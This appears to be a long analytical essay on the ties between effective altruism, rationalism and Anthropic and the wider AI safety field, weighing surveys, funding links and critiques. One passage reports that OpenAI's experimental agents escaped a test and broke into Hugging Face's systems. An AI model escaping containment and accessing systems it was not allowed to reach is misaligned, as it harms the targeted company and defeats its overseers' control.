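Dario Amodei was connected with the movement before it had its name. In 2010 he wrote a guest post for GiveWell's blog about whether to give $10,000 to a group that worked to prevent tuberculosis in adults or to one that vaccinated African children. He leaned towards the first because he thought an adult's death was perhaps two or three times as bad as an infant's. Karnofsky and Hassenfeld had started GiveWell to make exactly this kind of comparison. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, quotes the post as an example of alienating behaviour.

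At about the same time, Amodei signed Giving What We Can's 10% pledge. He is still number 43 on the charity's list, according to Madata's *Η Anthropic, η «υπόσχεση του 10%» και ο Αποτελεσματικός Αλτρουισμός*, a Greek summary of reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*. Tom Brown and Jack Clark have also signed, which makes three of the company's seven founders. Dozens of current and former employees have signed too, though they are few compared with a staff of thousands.

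The best record of Amodei's later ties is Open Philanthropy's 2017 disclosure of his advisory work and his links to Karnofsky, because the foundation wrote it at the time about its own conflicts of interest and had no reason to exaggerate. Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei's wedding website from the same year, which Shultz also quotes, describes them both as "excited about effective altruism". Over the years more than half of Anthropic's founding team lived in the house the Amodeis shared with Karnofsky, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s “Weird” Billionaire Boss Once Had A Plan To Pacify The Masses* (2026), which relays a *Wall Street Journal* profile.

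People have continued to move from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who had led Open Philanthropy's research into how soon advanced AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be, left at the end of October that year to help design Claude's character at Anthropic. He explained the decision in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025).

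### The early investors

Tallinn led Anthropic's first investment round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Huxiu's *起底Anthropic前史* (2026), a Chinese polemic against the company, gives these details, which match Anthropic's announcement at the time. The announcement also named Moskovitz and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt as investors. Bankman-Fried led the next round, of $580 million, in April 2022, and about $500 million of it came from his companies.

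When FTX went bankrupt that November, its administrators took over the shares. *Anthropic's S-1*, published by Augment, a marketplace for private shares, reports that the administrators sold the holding, roughly 8% of Anthropic, for $884 million in 2024. That sum probably covers only the first sale, of about two-thirds of the shares. A second sale a few months later brought in roughly $450 million. The proceeds went towards repaying FTX's creditors, so the movement's charities gained nothing from what would have been one of its donors' most profitable investments.

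Anthropic's first two funding rounds raised $704 million, about half a percent of the $141 billion it had raised by October 2026. By then its largest private investors included Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Early money matters out of proportion to its size, because a company that cannot pay for its first models never reaches the later rounds. But nobody knows whether ordinary venture capitalists would have provided that money if Tallinn and Bankman-Fried had refused.

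### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose, the responsible development of AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust that is meant to protect that purpose. The trustees have no financial interest in the company, and the trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. That majority is four of the seven directors, according to *Η Anthropic μπορεί να βοηθήσει καλύτερα την ανθρωπότητα* (2026), a Reuters column in Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος.

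The founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, so they can choose the remaining three directors even if every other shareholder votes against them. On paper, the trust's four directors can still outvote the founders' three. But the rationalist blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who has helped to allocate Tallinn's grants, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. OpenAI's staff sided with Sam Altman against their board in 2023, so trustees who tried to restrain a popular founder could easily face founders and employees acting together.

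The five original trustees, whom Anthropic named in 2023, all had links to effective altruism. Paul Christiano had advised Open Philanthropy. Zachary Robinson had worked there and now runs the Centre for Effective Altruism. Neil "Buddy" Shah had been a managing director of GiveWell, and Kanika Bahl ran a charity that GiveWell had recommended. Jason Matheny had been a researcher at Bostrom's institute and had founded a centre at Georgetown University with funding from Open Philanthropy.

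Shah chairs the trust today, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, but later appointees have come from outside the movement. They include Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist, and Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, whom Anthropic presented as an expert on how economies respond to disruption. Mowshowitz thinks the trust now looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The movement evidently supplied the people for the original design, and its influence over the trust has weakened since.

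### The giving pledges

Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares. The company's stock began trading on 19 November 2026, and at the end of that week Dario and Daniela Amodei each held a stake worth more than $21 billion. Each of their pledges was worth more than $17 billion, over four times what Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave to all causes between 2014 and late 2025.

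Anthropic is also putting shares equal to 5% of the company into a public benefit fund. Those shares were worth about $50 billion a few days after the listing, when the company was valued at just over $1 trillion. Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* cites a TechCrunch estimate that Anthropic and its employees have committed $156 billion in total, but adds that the founders' pledges are voluntary and can be withdrawn. The total also depends on the share price, which fell below the offering price within a week.

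### Influence and identity

The company's leaders have repeatedly denied belonging to the movement. In July 2023 Dario Amodei told a *New York Times* podcast that he did not consider himself an effective altruist, though he was "very sympathetic to a lot of it". Daniela Amodei told *Wired* in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology," and added that the term seemed a bit outdated. Amanda Askell, an early employee who helps write the principles that guide Claude, has said that effective altruism is not a theme of the organisation.

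The Amodeis made these statements after FTX collapsed, when the label had become embarrassing, so they had an obvious motive to disown it. The record does not contradict them, though Shultz thinks they are being dishonest. A wedding website shows what two people were excited about in 2017, but it can't show how one of them thought of herself eight years later. Dario Amodei made his pledge and wrote his blog post before anyone had chosen the name "effective altruism", and a person can keep reasoning the same way without ever adopting the name.

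Whether the Amodeis are effective altruists depends mostly on what they call themselves, so only evidence that they said otherwise in private could prove them wrong. If Dario Amodei had told colleagues in 2024 that he was one, for example, his denials would be false. The movement's influence on Anthropic is a separate question, which depends on whether the company would have made different decisions without it. Letters and messages from 2020 could show how far the founders' reasons for leaving OpenAI came from arguments they had met through Karnofsky and his circle. Records of how the company chose its first trustees would also help.

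The founders' donations will be better evidence of the movement's influence on them than any interview. Donations to AI safety would show little, since anyone who runs an AI company might worry about its dangers. If the founders fund malaria nets and farm animal welfare based on estimates of the good done per dollar, they are still using the movement's methods, whatever they call themselves. If they give mostly to universities and hospitals they happen to know, the influence has probably faded.

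The company's business conduct is harder to interpret. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors that it would not slow down unilaterally, and that it would lose to its rivals unless it got AI systems to improve their successors. Any ambitious company might say the same, but so might a longtermist who thought careful developers should stay ahead of careless ones.

### Coxon's resignation

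Alarm inside the AI companies had been growing since July, when OpenAI's experimental agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 28 July about 1,300 employees of the leading American AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the government to slow the automation of AI development. On 6 September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that he feared nobody was prepared for continued rapid progress. RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji* reports that he called for a coordinated slowdown.

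Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, resigned two days later. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge quantities of text, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives", and that people who worked there sincerely believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He left two months before he would have received his shares, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*.

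Coxon read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school and joined a rationalist circle in London after university, according to a *Wall Street Journal* profile that Hindustan Times ran as *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. However, his career does not look like a campaigner's, since he worked on making models more capable and turned down a friend's plea to stop. A former colleague remembered him as a normal researcher who was not especially vocal about safety.

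*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Coxon's former employer, Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, unless governments regulated it or the companies slowed down together. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put it at 70%. These are personal judgements, and the gap between them shows how little evidence anyone has to base an estimate on. On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay calling for limits on the pace of development, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI endorsed it within hours.

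### The attacks on effective altruism

The Trump administration wanted faster AI development and feared losing ground to China. On 14 September the president told Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, that the idea of AI taking over was "a hoax". At about the same time, the Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, called the ideology behind AI safety "pretty dystopian", and Trump's adviser David Sacks spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*).

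Officials could also have attacked Altman and Elon Musk, who had called for a slowdown too, but Anthropic was a convenient target because it had already quarrelled with the administration that year. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, interprets the attacks as an attempt to discredit public anxiety about AI before it led to legislation.

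The most detailed attack was a memo that circulated in the White House later that month. Axios obtained it, and *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) attributes it to a political adviser to Trump who does not work for the White House. Some later reports call it a White House memo, which gives it more official standing than the evidence supports. Its author claimed that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "shrimp over families" and "future hypothetical people over the living". The author also named Dario Amodei among the people who built the movement and called his family's ties to Karnofsky "the Anthropic knot".

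The family ties are real, but Amodei was an early donor and adviser, not a founder of the movement. The line about hypothetical people caricatures strong longtermism, which many effective altruists reject. The author also listed abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds, but did not directly connect any of them to Amodei.

Effective altruists responded mainly by explaining themselves. In *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), an AFP report from 9 November carried by Khaleej Times, Robinson said the movement's ideas were "just strange enough" for people to sincerely misinterpret them, and he saw the attention as a chance to be more open. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, thought it was good that the movement had no leader or spokesman, even if its story sometimes went untold.

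Robinson also said it would be wrong to equate effective altruism with AI safety, because global health had received much more money for many years. That was true of Open Philanthropy's grants in 2017 but may not be true in 2026, when Coefficient alone expects to spend more than $1 billion on AI safety.

### The claim of a coordinated network

Some critics go further and argue that effective altruists organised the alarm. The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, published the fullest version, describing a "premeditated effort" to win support for a slowdown. It traced links between the movement and several groups that took part in the events:

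| Group | What it did | Links the newspaper reports |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelight AI Standards | Helped to organise the employees' letter | One of its leaders was a director at Longview Philanthropy |
| Encode AI | Helped to organise the letter; its lawyer quickly reposted Coxon | Money from Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute |
| METR | Investigated the Hugging Face attack | Began inside Christiano's Alignment Research Center |
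| Redwood Research | Investigated the attack with METR | Money from Coefficient, the FTX Future Fund and Tallinn's fund |

Most of these links are easy to confirm from job histories and lists of grants, though the newspaper makes some mistakes, such as crediting Tallinn with founding and leading the Future of Life Institute when he was one of five founders. The links also make it fair to question the independence of METR and Redwood, which investigated an accident at OpenAI, because people close to both organisations have personal ties to the head of OpenAI's main rival.

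But the links are weak evidence of a plot. Coefficient supplies most of the field's philanthropic money, so almost any group in the field will have some connection to it. Suppose 90% of such groups would have a link without any coordination, and all of them would with it. By Bayes' rule, finding a link multiplies the odds of coordination by 1/0.9, or about 1.1. A reader who initially thought a plot was 20% likely should now think it about 22% likely.

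The timing of Coxon's announcement is better evidence, at least of planned publicity. His account on X was less than a week old and had no followers. *The Wall Street Journal* published its interview with him 18 minutes before he posted, and within 15 minutes of his post people from AI safety groups were sharing it. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Ben Goertzel (2026) calls this a media strategy by an organised ideological group. Goertzel knows the rationalists well because he was once the Singularity Institute's director of research, and he has reasons to oppose a slowdown because he has spent his career trying to build general AI. Even he grants that Coxon's fears seem heartfelt.

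Coxon says he decided on his own to leave and then asked friends and members of the AI safety community for advice. This would explain the interview and the quick support. To show that others had organized his resignation, the newspaper would have needed evidence such as messages in which they recruited him or chose the date, or a grant that paid for him to resign. It produced none. Its story also begins with an attack by OpenAI's own agents, which no campaigner arranged. Advocates who had spent years preparing for such an incident were quick to use it, as environmental groups are after an oil spill.

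Another theory is that the large AI companies want rules that would hold back smaller competitors. This is somewhat plausible, because a slowdown that binds everyone would protect whoever is ahead. But that motive is profit, which companies could pursue without any influence from effective altruism.

In November critics extended the accusation to journalism. Freedom Bunker's *Follow The Money* (2026) pointed out that the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism funds both Transformer, a newsletter that had called for Huang to resign from Nvidia during a scandal, and a new podcast that covered the scandal heavily. Tarbell's main funder is Coefficient, whose chief donor, Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Huang resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia's board brought him back on the 23rd. Readers should know about this chain of funding, which the newsletter's article on Huang did not mention.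 But the story was major news that outlets with other funders also pursued, and nobody has shown that Coefficient influenced the coverage.

One good way to test the theory is to see whether people outside the network have reached the same conclusion. The chief executives who endorsed Amodei's essay are poor examples of outsiders. Musk paid for the first safety grants, Altman's company took Open Philanthropy's $30 million, and Tallinn invested in DeepMind. Pachocki is a better example, since he called for a slowdown before Coxon resigned and the newspaper does not mention him. Geoffrey Hinton is another, having spent decades developing neural networks before he left Google in 2023 to speak freely about their dangers. Both men knew the movement's arguments, as everyone in the field does by now, but neither owed his career to the movement.

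In a *Politico* poll that Forlini cites, 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. The concern has spread far beyond effective altruists, but the poll doesn't show that people arrived at it independently, since they had been reading about warnings like Coxon's. A writer at Talking Points Memo, a left-leaning news site, found the popular versions of effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism absurd. He was uneasy that so many of the people raising the alarm held these views, but did not think this showed that AI was safe.

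## How far these movements shaped the field

The histories of MIRI, OpenAI and Anthropic follow people who already had ties to rationalism or effective altruism, so they cannot show how many safety researchers entered the field by other routes. Surveys and publication counts cover more of the field, but their results depend heavily on who is asked or which papers are classed as "AI safety".

### What led people into longtermist work

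In autumn 2020 Open Philanthropy asked about 200 people, most of them involved or interested in longtermist work, what had most increased the good they expected to do. Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* reports that when respondents divided the credit among 34 organisations, writings and groups, organisations received 60–70%, writings 20–30%, and meetup groups and discussion platforms 10–20%. Another question asked about the few largest influences on each respondent, including individuals who had given advice or made introductions. On that question, these individuals received about 30% of the credit, twice as much as all the writings.

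The strongest performers across several measures were 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, local and university groups, and the works of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Singer. OpenAI, the Center for Applied Rationality and LessWrong matched them on only some measures. Singer is best known for writing about poverty and animals, so his place on the list suggests that some people came to longtermism through his drowning child argument. Respondents reported bad experiences with rationalist organisations and writings more often than with the others, although some of the rationalist ones still had a large positive effect overall.

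Projects differed much less in influence than Open Philanthropy had expected they might. It had thought a few might be more than a hundred times as influential as the rest. But the student groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard stood out, receiving 40–55% of the credit that went to effective altruist groups of any kind. On average, respondents first heard of effective altruism or related ideas at age 20.

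The survey was by invitation only, and Open Philanthropy's staff and advisers mostly invited people they knew and considered promising. They were also looking for people whom the movement had influenced. Selecting people this way can overstate the movement's share of the field. Suppose 300 of a field's 1,000 researchers came through the movement. If the staff and advisers know and invite 60% of those 300 but only 5% of the other 700, the sample will have 180 people from the movement and 35 from outside it. People from the movement would then make up 84% of the sample, although they are only 30% of the field.

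The survey is therefore useful for comparing routes through the movement, but not for comparing the movement with a computer science degree or an interest in robotics. Rose also warns that it mostly records success stories, since people the movement had driven away would not have been on the list. Most of the influences it recorded date from 2015 to 2018.

### The Effective Altruism Survey

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to the movement, runs a larger survey that people can join without a personal invitation. The latest edition, from 2024, had 2,078 respondents. They chose one place where they first heard of effective altruism and any number of things that helped them get involved.

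| Source | First heard of EA there | Helped them get involved |
|---|---|---|
| Personal contact | 17.9% | 45% |
| 80,000 Hours | 15.8% | 59.2% |
| Astral Codex Ten | 8.4% | 25.4% |
| Local or university group | about 8% | 30.6% |
| LessWrong | under 10% | about 20% |

In 2014 LessWrong had been the largest source of all, at 39.1%. Its decline fits the site's own loss of activity in the following years, but the movement had also found many other ways to reach people. Among the 220 respondents who gave details of the book, article or blog post that introduced them to effective altruism, 34.7% named Singer as the author, 18.9% MacAskill and only 3.7% Yudkowsky. (Some readers of his Harry Potter story had ticked LessWrong instead.)

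The figures partly reflect who advertised the survey. About 15% of respondents came to it through Astral Codex Ten. Without them, the share who first heard of effective altruism through the blog falls from 8.4% to 4.6%. Similarly, the share for 80,000 Hours falls from 15.8% to 11.5% without the respondents it referred to the survey.

Survey respondents' priorities have changed since the movement's early years. Ballan reports in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* that about 70% of some 1,850 respondents rated AI risk as a top or near-top priority, and about 70% said the same of global health and poverty. Only AI risk and animal welfare have risen steadily in the ratings since the survey first included them. Asked to divide the movement's resources, respondents gave 35% to longtermist causes on average and 36.6% to helping people in the near term. The most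 engaged respondents gave 38.9% to longtermist causes and 29.6% to near-term help. The people who run the movement are thus likely to care more about AI than its less engaged members do.

Ballan also reports that respondents who endorsed longtermism, or who favoured projects with a small chance of a very large effect, tended to rate AI risk higher, while those inclined to defer to mainstream experts tended to rate it lower. One would expect this if Bostrom's argument had persuaded people, but the influence could also run the other way, because someone already frightened of AI has a reason to find longtermism attractive.

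Men made up 68.8% of respondents, and 75% were white. The average age was 32, and 70% placed themselves on the political left or centre-left. About 30% of those who named a university had attended one of the world's top 25. Rethink Priorities' *Demographics*, an analysis of an earlier edition, explains that nobody can establish how representative its sample is, because there is no complete list of effective altruists to check it against. Changes over time are also uncertain, because the 2024 survey had about 40% fewer respondents than the previous one, in 2022, and researchers could trace only about a quarter of the earlier respondents in the new data. The others may have left the movement, skipped the survey or given a different email address.

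### Career advice and training

MacAskill and Benjamin Todd founded 80,000 Hours in 2011 to help people choose work that does a lot of good. Its name is the number of hours in a 40-year career, at 40 hours a week and 50 weeks a year. It publishes career guides, a podcast and a list of jobs, and advises people individually. In March 2025 it announced that it would focus on helping people make the arrival of artificial general intelligence go well, because it thought such systems might appear by 2030. It kept its older articles on other causes but planned to put little new effort into them.

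The decision matters because 80,000 Hours has become one of the main ways people enter the movement. Among the most recent recruits in the 2024 survey, 24.6% first heard of effective altruism there. Someone who visits the site for general career advice will now find the case for working on AI almost at once. Forlini reports that many effective altruists have already gone to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

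Other programmes teach the subject itself. In 2021 effective altruists in Cambridge began running AGI Safety Fundamentals, a reading course that the researcher Richard Ngo had designed. The organisation behind it became BlueDot Impact. MATS, which started at about the same time, pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for several weeks. Evan Hubinger, now at Anthropic, was one of its first mentors.

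These programmes give newcomers a reading list, a supervisor and colleagues, as a university department does for its doctoral students. They filled a gap, because few departments taught the subject in 2021. It is harder to estimate how many people became researchers because of them. MATS had more than seven applicants for each place in 2023, and the people it chose may have been determined and able enough to enter the field anyway. Following the careers of applicants who only just missed a place would give a better estimate than counting successful graduates.

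### The views of alignment researchers

Surveys of effective altruists reveal little about alignment researchers, many of whom may not belong to the movement. In 2024 AE Studio, a software company that also works on alignment, surveyed alignment researchers. About 125 took part, according to *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024). A parallel survey covered effective altruists, and AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* gives a combined total of about 375 participants.

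Berg later wrote that the alignment researchers in the sample broadly supported pausing AI development or slowing it dramatically. He and his colleagues also trained a program to predict each researcher's answer from measures of personality, values and moral attitudes. The most useful predictor was how much a person valued liberty, which in this kind of questionnaire means a dislike of domination and coercion. This result alone doesn't show whether people who valued liberty tended to favour a pause or oppose one.

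If everyone in the field reasoned from longtermism, views about the future would probably separate supporters of a pause from opponents better than views about liberty do. The result therefore suggests that alignment researchers bring other moral concerns to the subject. The evidence is weak because a program trained on data from about 125 people can easily find a pattern that would not appear in a second sample, and researchers who dislike surveys or avoid the movement's websites may never have seen the questionnaire.

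### Counting papers

*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defines AI safety research as research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Many researchers would accept this definition if asked, but in practice they often treat work on biased algorithms, privacy and misinformation as marginal and reserve the name for work on catastrophic harm from future systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want the field to actually use the broad definition, partly because the boundary affects which experts governments listen to. Under that definition, the movements' influence on the field also appears smaller, since research on discrimination developed separately.

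"Researching Alignment Research" (2022), by Jan Kirchner and colleagues, is one of the narrower studies. They collected research papers and posts from LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and used software to sort the texts by similarity. They found a fast-growing field with several subfields developing in parallel. A program they trained on alignment papers could also pick out relevant papers they had missed, so alignment writing evidently has recognisable content of its own. But much of their collection came from the movement's own websites, so the movement was bound to look central.

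For *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed research for AI papers whose titles, abstracts or keywords included words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They added papers connected to eleven influential ones, read the results and kept 383 out of nearly 2,800. The largest group concerned noise and outliers, such as classifiers that fail when their training data contain wrong labels. The smallest group concerned undesirable behaviour. It included work on corrigibility and on agents that modify their own code, the problems closest to MIRI's.

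Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of older work on the safety of aircraft, medicines and other technologies. They have strong evidence that much safety research deals with ordinary engineering problems, but weaker evidence about its origins, because two fields can work on similar problems without one having come from the other. Searching for the word "robust" also brought in a great deal of statistics research by people who might never have called it AI safety. But the search stopped in November 2023 and left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, which Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge are central to some safety researchers.

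*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) applies a narrower definition to a much larger collection. A language model assigned each of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 to one category, based on its title and abstract. "Safety" covered work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Robustness in ordinary systems was a separate category, so many of the papers that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh counted would not have counted as safety here. On this definition, safety grew from about 35 papers (0.5%) in 2020 to about 1,290 (6.4%) in 2025 and overtook ethics.

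| Study | What counted as safety | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kirchner and colleagues | Alignment posts and papers, many from the movement's own sites | A fast-growing field with several subfields |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Mostly peer-reviewed papers on safe, robust or aligned AI | Mostly practical problems in existing systems |
| Silva | Conference papers on misalignment, misuse and catastrophe | Growth from 0.5% to 6.4% of papers |
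| Roytburg and Miller | Conference papers matching a list of 114 safety terms | Little collaboration with ethics researchers |

The growth that Silva measured is good evidence that ideas once confined to a few blogs have reached the main conferences, but it can't show how researchers came across them. A student who joined the field in 2024 may have learned about misalignment from ChatGPT's faults or from a supervisor. The number of papers would probably have risen after ChatGPT's release whatever effective altruists did.

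### Safety and ethics

Roytburg and Miller asked whether AI safety researchers work with AI ethics researchers, who study fairness, accountability and the present harms of AI. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences and narrowed them to 6,442 using lists of 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then a check with a language model. They classed papers that matched only safety terms as pure safety, those that matched only ethics terms as pure ethics, and the remaining 9.5% as mixed.

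In a network linking authors who had written papers together, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics. If the network's pure safety and pure ethics authors had paired up at random, about 51% would have. Just 5% of papers supplied more than 85% of the links between the two fields.

The divide may be less complete than this suggests. The network included only people with at least two papers, and 51% of them had used the vocabulary of both fields at some point, even if they seldom wrote with people from the other field. But the study excluded preprints and forum posts, where the safety researchers with the fewest ties to the other field might be expected to publish.

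Roytburg and Miller trace the split to two old complaints. Ethics researchers object that fear of extinction draws money and attention away from people whom AI already harms. Engineers object that calls for justice are often too vague to build into a system. The first complaint is directly about longtermism, but engineers would have the second even without it.

A difference in methods may explain much of the separation between AI safety and AI ethics. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17, most of them contacted through a conference that brings the two fields together. Technical researchers tended to see less value in studies with human participants and to collaborate less across disciplines. The sample was broad, since anyone who said they worked on safety or ethics could take part, but people who attend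 a joint conference are probably friendlier to the other field than most. A division by training even among them suggests that the gap isn't only a dispute over effective altruism.

### The epistemic community

In "Building the Epistemic Community of AI Safety" (2023), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examine how people in the field came to share beliefs. They studied four activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting when advanced AI will arrive, safety research, and prize competitions for essays and solutions. They argue that overlapping communities interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one, and that its ways of recruiting people and producing knowledge support each other.

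In 1992, the political scientist Peter Haas popularized the term "epistemic community" for a network of experts who share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy they want governments to adopt. The term isn't an insult. Haas applied it to the scientists who helped protect the ozone layer, whose conclusions were correct and who also had close ties and a common aim.

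Beliefs in the community that Ahmed and her colleagues describe might reinforce one another. A forecast that powerful AI is near gives career advisers a reason to send people into safety research. Some of those people go on to produce forecasts, judge prizes or advise newcomers. At every step, someone who doubts the forecast is more likely to leave, so agreement among those who remain is weaker evidence than it looks. Silva describes the community as dynamic but insular, mostly outside universities, with its own vocabulary and sources.

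The study does not describe the whole field. It covers four activities in which the movement is especially active, so a university engineer who tests self-driving cars and never reads the forums would hardly appear in it. Observing how people reach agreement also cannot show whether they are mistaken. Ahmed and her colleagues examined the community in the years around ChatGPT's release, before AI safety became a regular subject at the large conferences. Newcomers today have more ways to learn the subject from people outside the network.

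### The TESCREAL thesis

In "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024), Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, argue that seven ideologies form one tradition descended from the eugenics movement of the twentieth century. The acronym lists them: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. (Modern cosmists look forward to humans merging with machines and spreading through space.) Gebru and Torres argue that this tradition motivates both the race to build general AI and the effort to make it safe.

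Part of this genealogy is easy to confirm, since Bostrom and the Singularity Institute's founders all came from the transhumanist movement. The link to eugenics is largely through Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s and was president of Britain's Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Bostrom included "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children, in his 2002 list of existential risks, though he thought it unlikely to matter. In 1996 he had sent the Extropians a racist email, for which he apologised in January 2023.

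Gebru and Torres distinguish an older eugenics, which relied on selective breeding and forced sterilisation, from a newer one, in which people would use genetic technology to improve their children or themselves. Most transhumanists think the crucial difference is that people choose the newer kind freely. Gebru and Torres reply that both kinds rank people by traits such as intelligence, and that the older prejudices have survived.

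The thesis explains AI safety less well. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people must be sure the purpose they give a machine is the one they really want, a concern now called the alignment problem. Singer's essay on famine, the source of much of effective altruism, came from moral philosophy and owed nothing to Huxley. Other computer scientists came to AI safety through reinforcement learning or control engineering.

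Even a complete account of where these arguments came from would not refute them. Francis Galton, Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher were eugenicists who developed much of modern statistics, and researchers on every side of this dispute still use their methods. An argument's origins matter if it has inherited a bad assumption from them. The claim that a capable machine could have harmful goals assumes only that a machine could become very good at bringing about the outcomes its goals favour, which doesn't require ranking human beings by intelligence. Talk of a superintelligence that surpasses people on a single scale is more open to the criticism, because it treats intelligence as one quantity that a mind can have more of.

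The members of the bundle also want different things. Ben Goertzel, who has written a cosmist manifesto, opposes slowing AI down, while Yudkowsky campaigns for an international halt. Karnofsky, as head of GiveWell, declined for years to recommend the Singularity Institute. In 2023 James Hughes and Eli Sennesh objected that the label also leaves out transhumanism's left-wing tradition. Gebru and Torres can reply that people may share the goal of a technological utopia while disagreeing about how to reach it. In Silva's summary of their argument, fear of an apocalypse drives believers to be the first to build powerful AI. This fairly describes some of the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic, but it does not describe Yudkowsky after he changed his mind, or a donor who buys only malaria nets.

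The thesis is most useful as a challenge to what the field counts as a serious harm. Silva found that only 11% of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers, and that 8 of 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. Part of this gap comes from the definitions, which put work mainly about discrimination in the ethics category. The figures also cover only titles and abstracts, so they miss any discussion of race that appears only in a paper's main text. Still, safety researchers could study whether a model's safeguards work equally well for different groups of people, and hardly any abstracts describe such work.

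Someone who follows Yudkowsky in counting only the size of a harm will rank extinction above discrimination whenever the probability of extinction is large enough. A critic can accept that calculation and still point out that discrimination is already documented, while the probability of extinction is a judgement made largely by people who share friends, funders and reading lists.

### Charges of cultishness

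The most serious accusations concern the Zizians, a small group that formed around a blogger who wrote as Ziz and had attended workshops at the Center for Applied Rationality. Its members combined militant veganism with their own theories of the mind and decision-making. They fell out with the rationalist organisations, and in November 2019 police arrested four of them at a protest outside a retreat for the centre's alumni.

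Authorities have linked people around the group to six deaths between 2022 and 2025. In 2022, a California landlord named Curtis Lind was badly wounded in an attack, during which he shot and killed one associate of the group. Lind was killed in January 2025. Three days later, a Border Patrol agent, David Maland, and another associate died in a shootout in Vermont. The other two people who died were the parents of a third associate. Prosecutors have charged several people with murder.

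The group took some of its vocabulary from the rationalists. According to press reports, Ziz drew on decision theory to argue that one should never give in to a threat, whatever the cost. Functional decision theory does support refusing blackmail, but nothing in it supports attacking anyone. Rationalists had published warnings about the group well before the killings of 2025. The actions of a few violent people whom the community had already shunned are weak evidence about its thousands of other members, and even weaker evidence about AI researchers who never belonged to it.

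Insiders' own admissions about the community are more informative. Anna Salamon told NBC News in 2025 that, looking back, she and her colleagues had been creating the conditions for a cult. Jessica Taylor, a mathematician who helped develop logical induction, wrote in 2021 that secrecy and fear at MIRI had contributed to her breakdown, though other members disputed parts of her account. The rationalist writer Ozy Brennan, in "Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?" (2025), counts perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs, most far less harmful than the Zizians.

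Brennan thinks the Sequences attract people who hope that better thinking will let them save the world, and that some of them look for a leader who can teach it. The danger grows when such a group lives and works together, spends long hours analysing its members' minds and believes that everything depends on its success. Yudkowsky warned in a 2007 post, "Every Cause Wants to Be a Cult", that any group with a purpose drifts towards becoming a cult unless its members keep resisting. This pressure is weaker for a researcher with a university post and friends who are not interested in the subject than for one whose employer, landlord and closest friends all belong to the same community.
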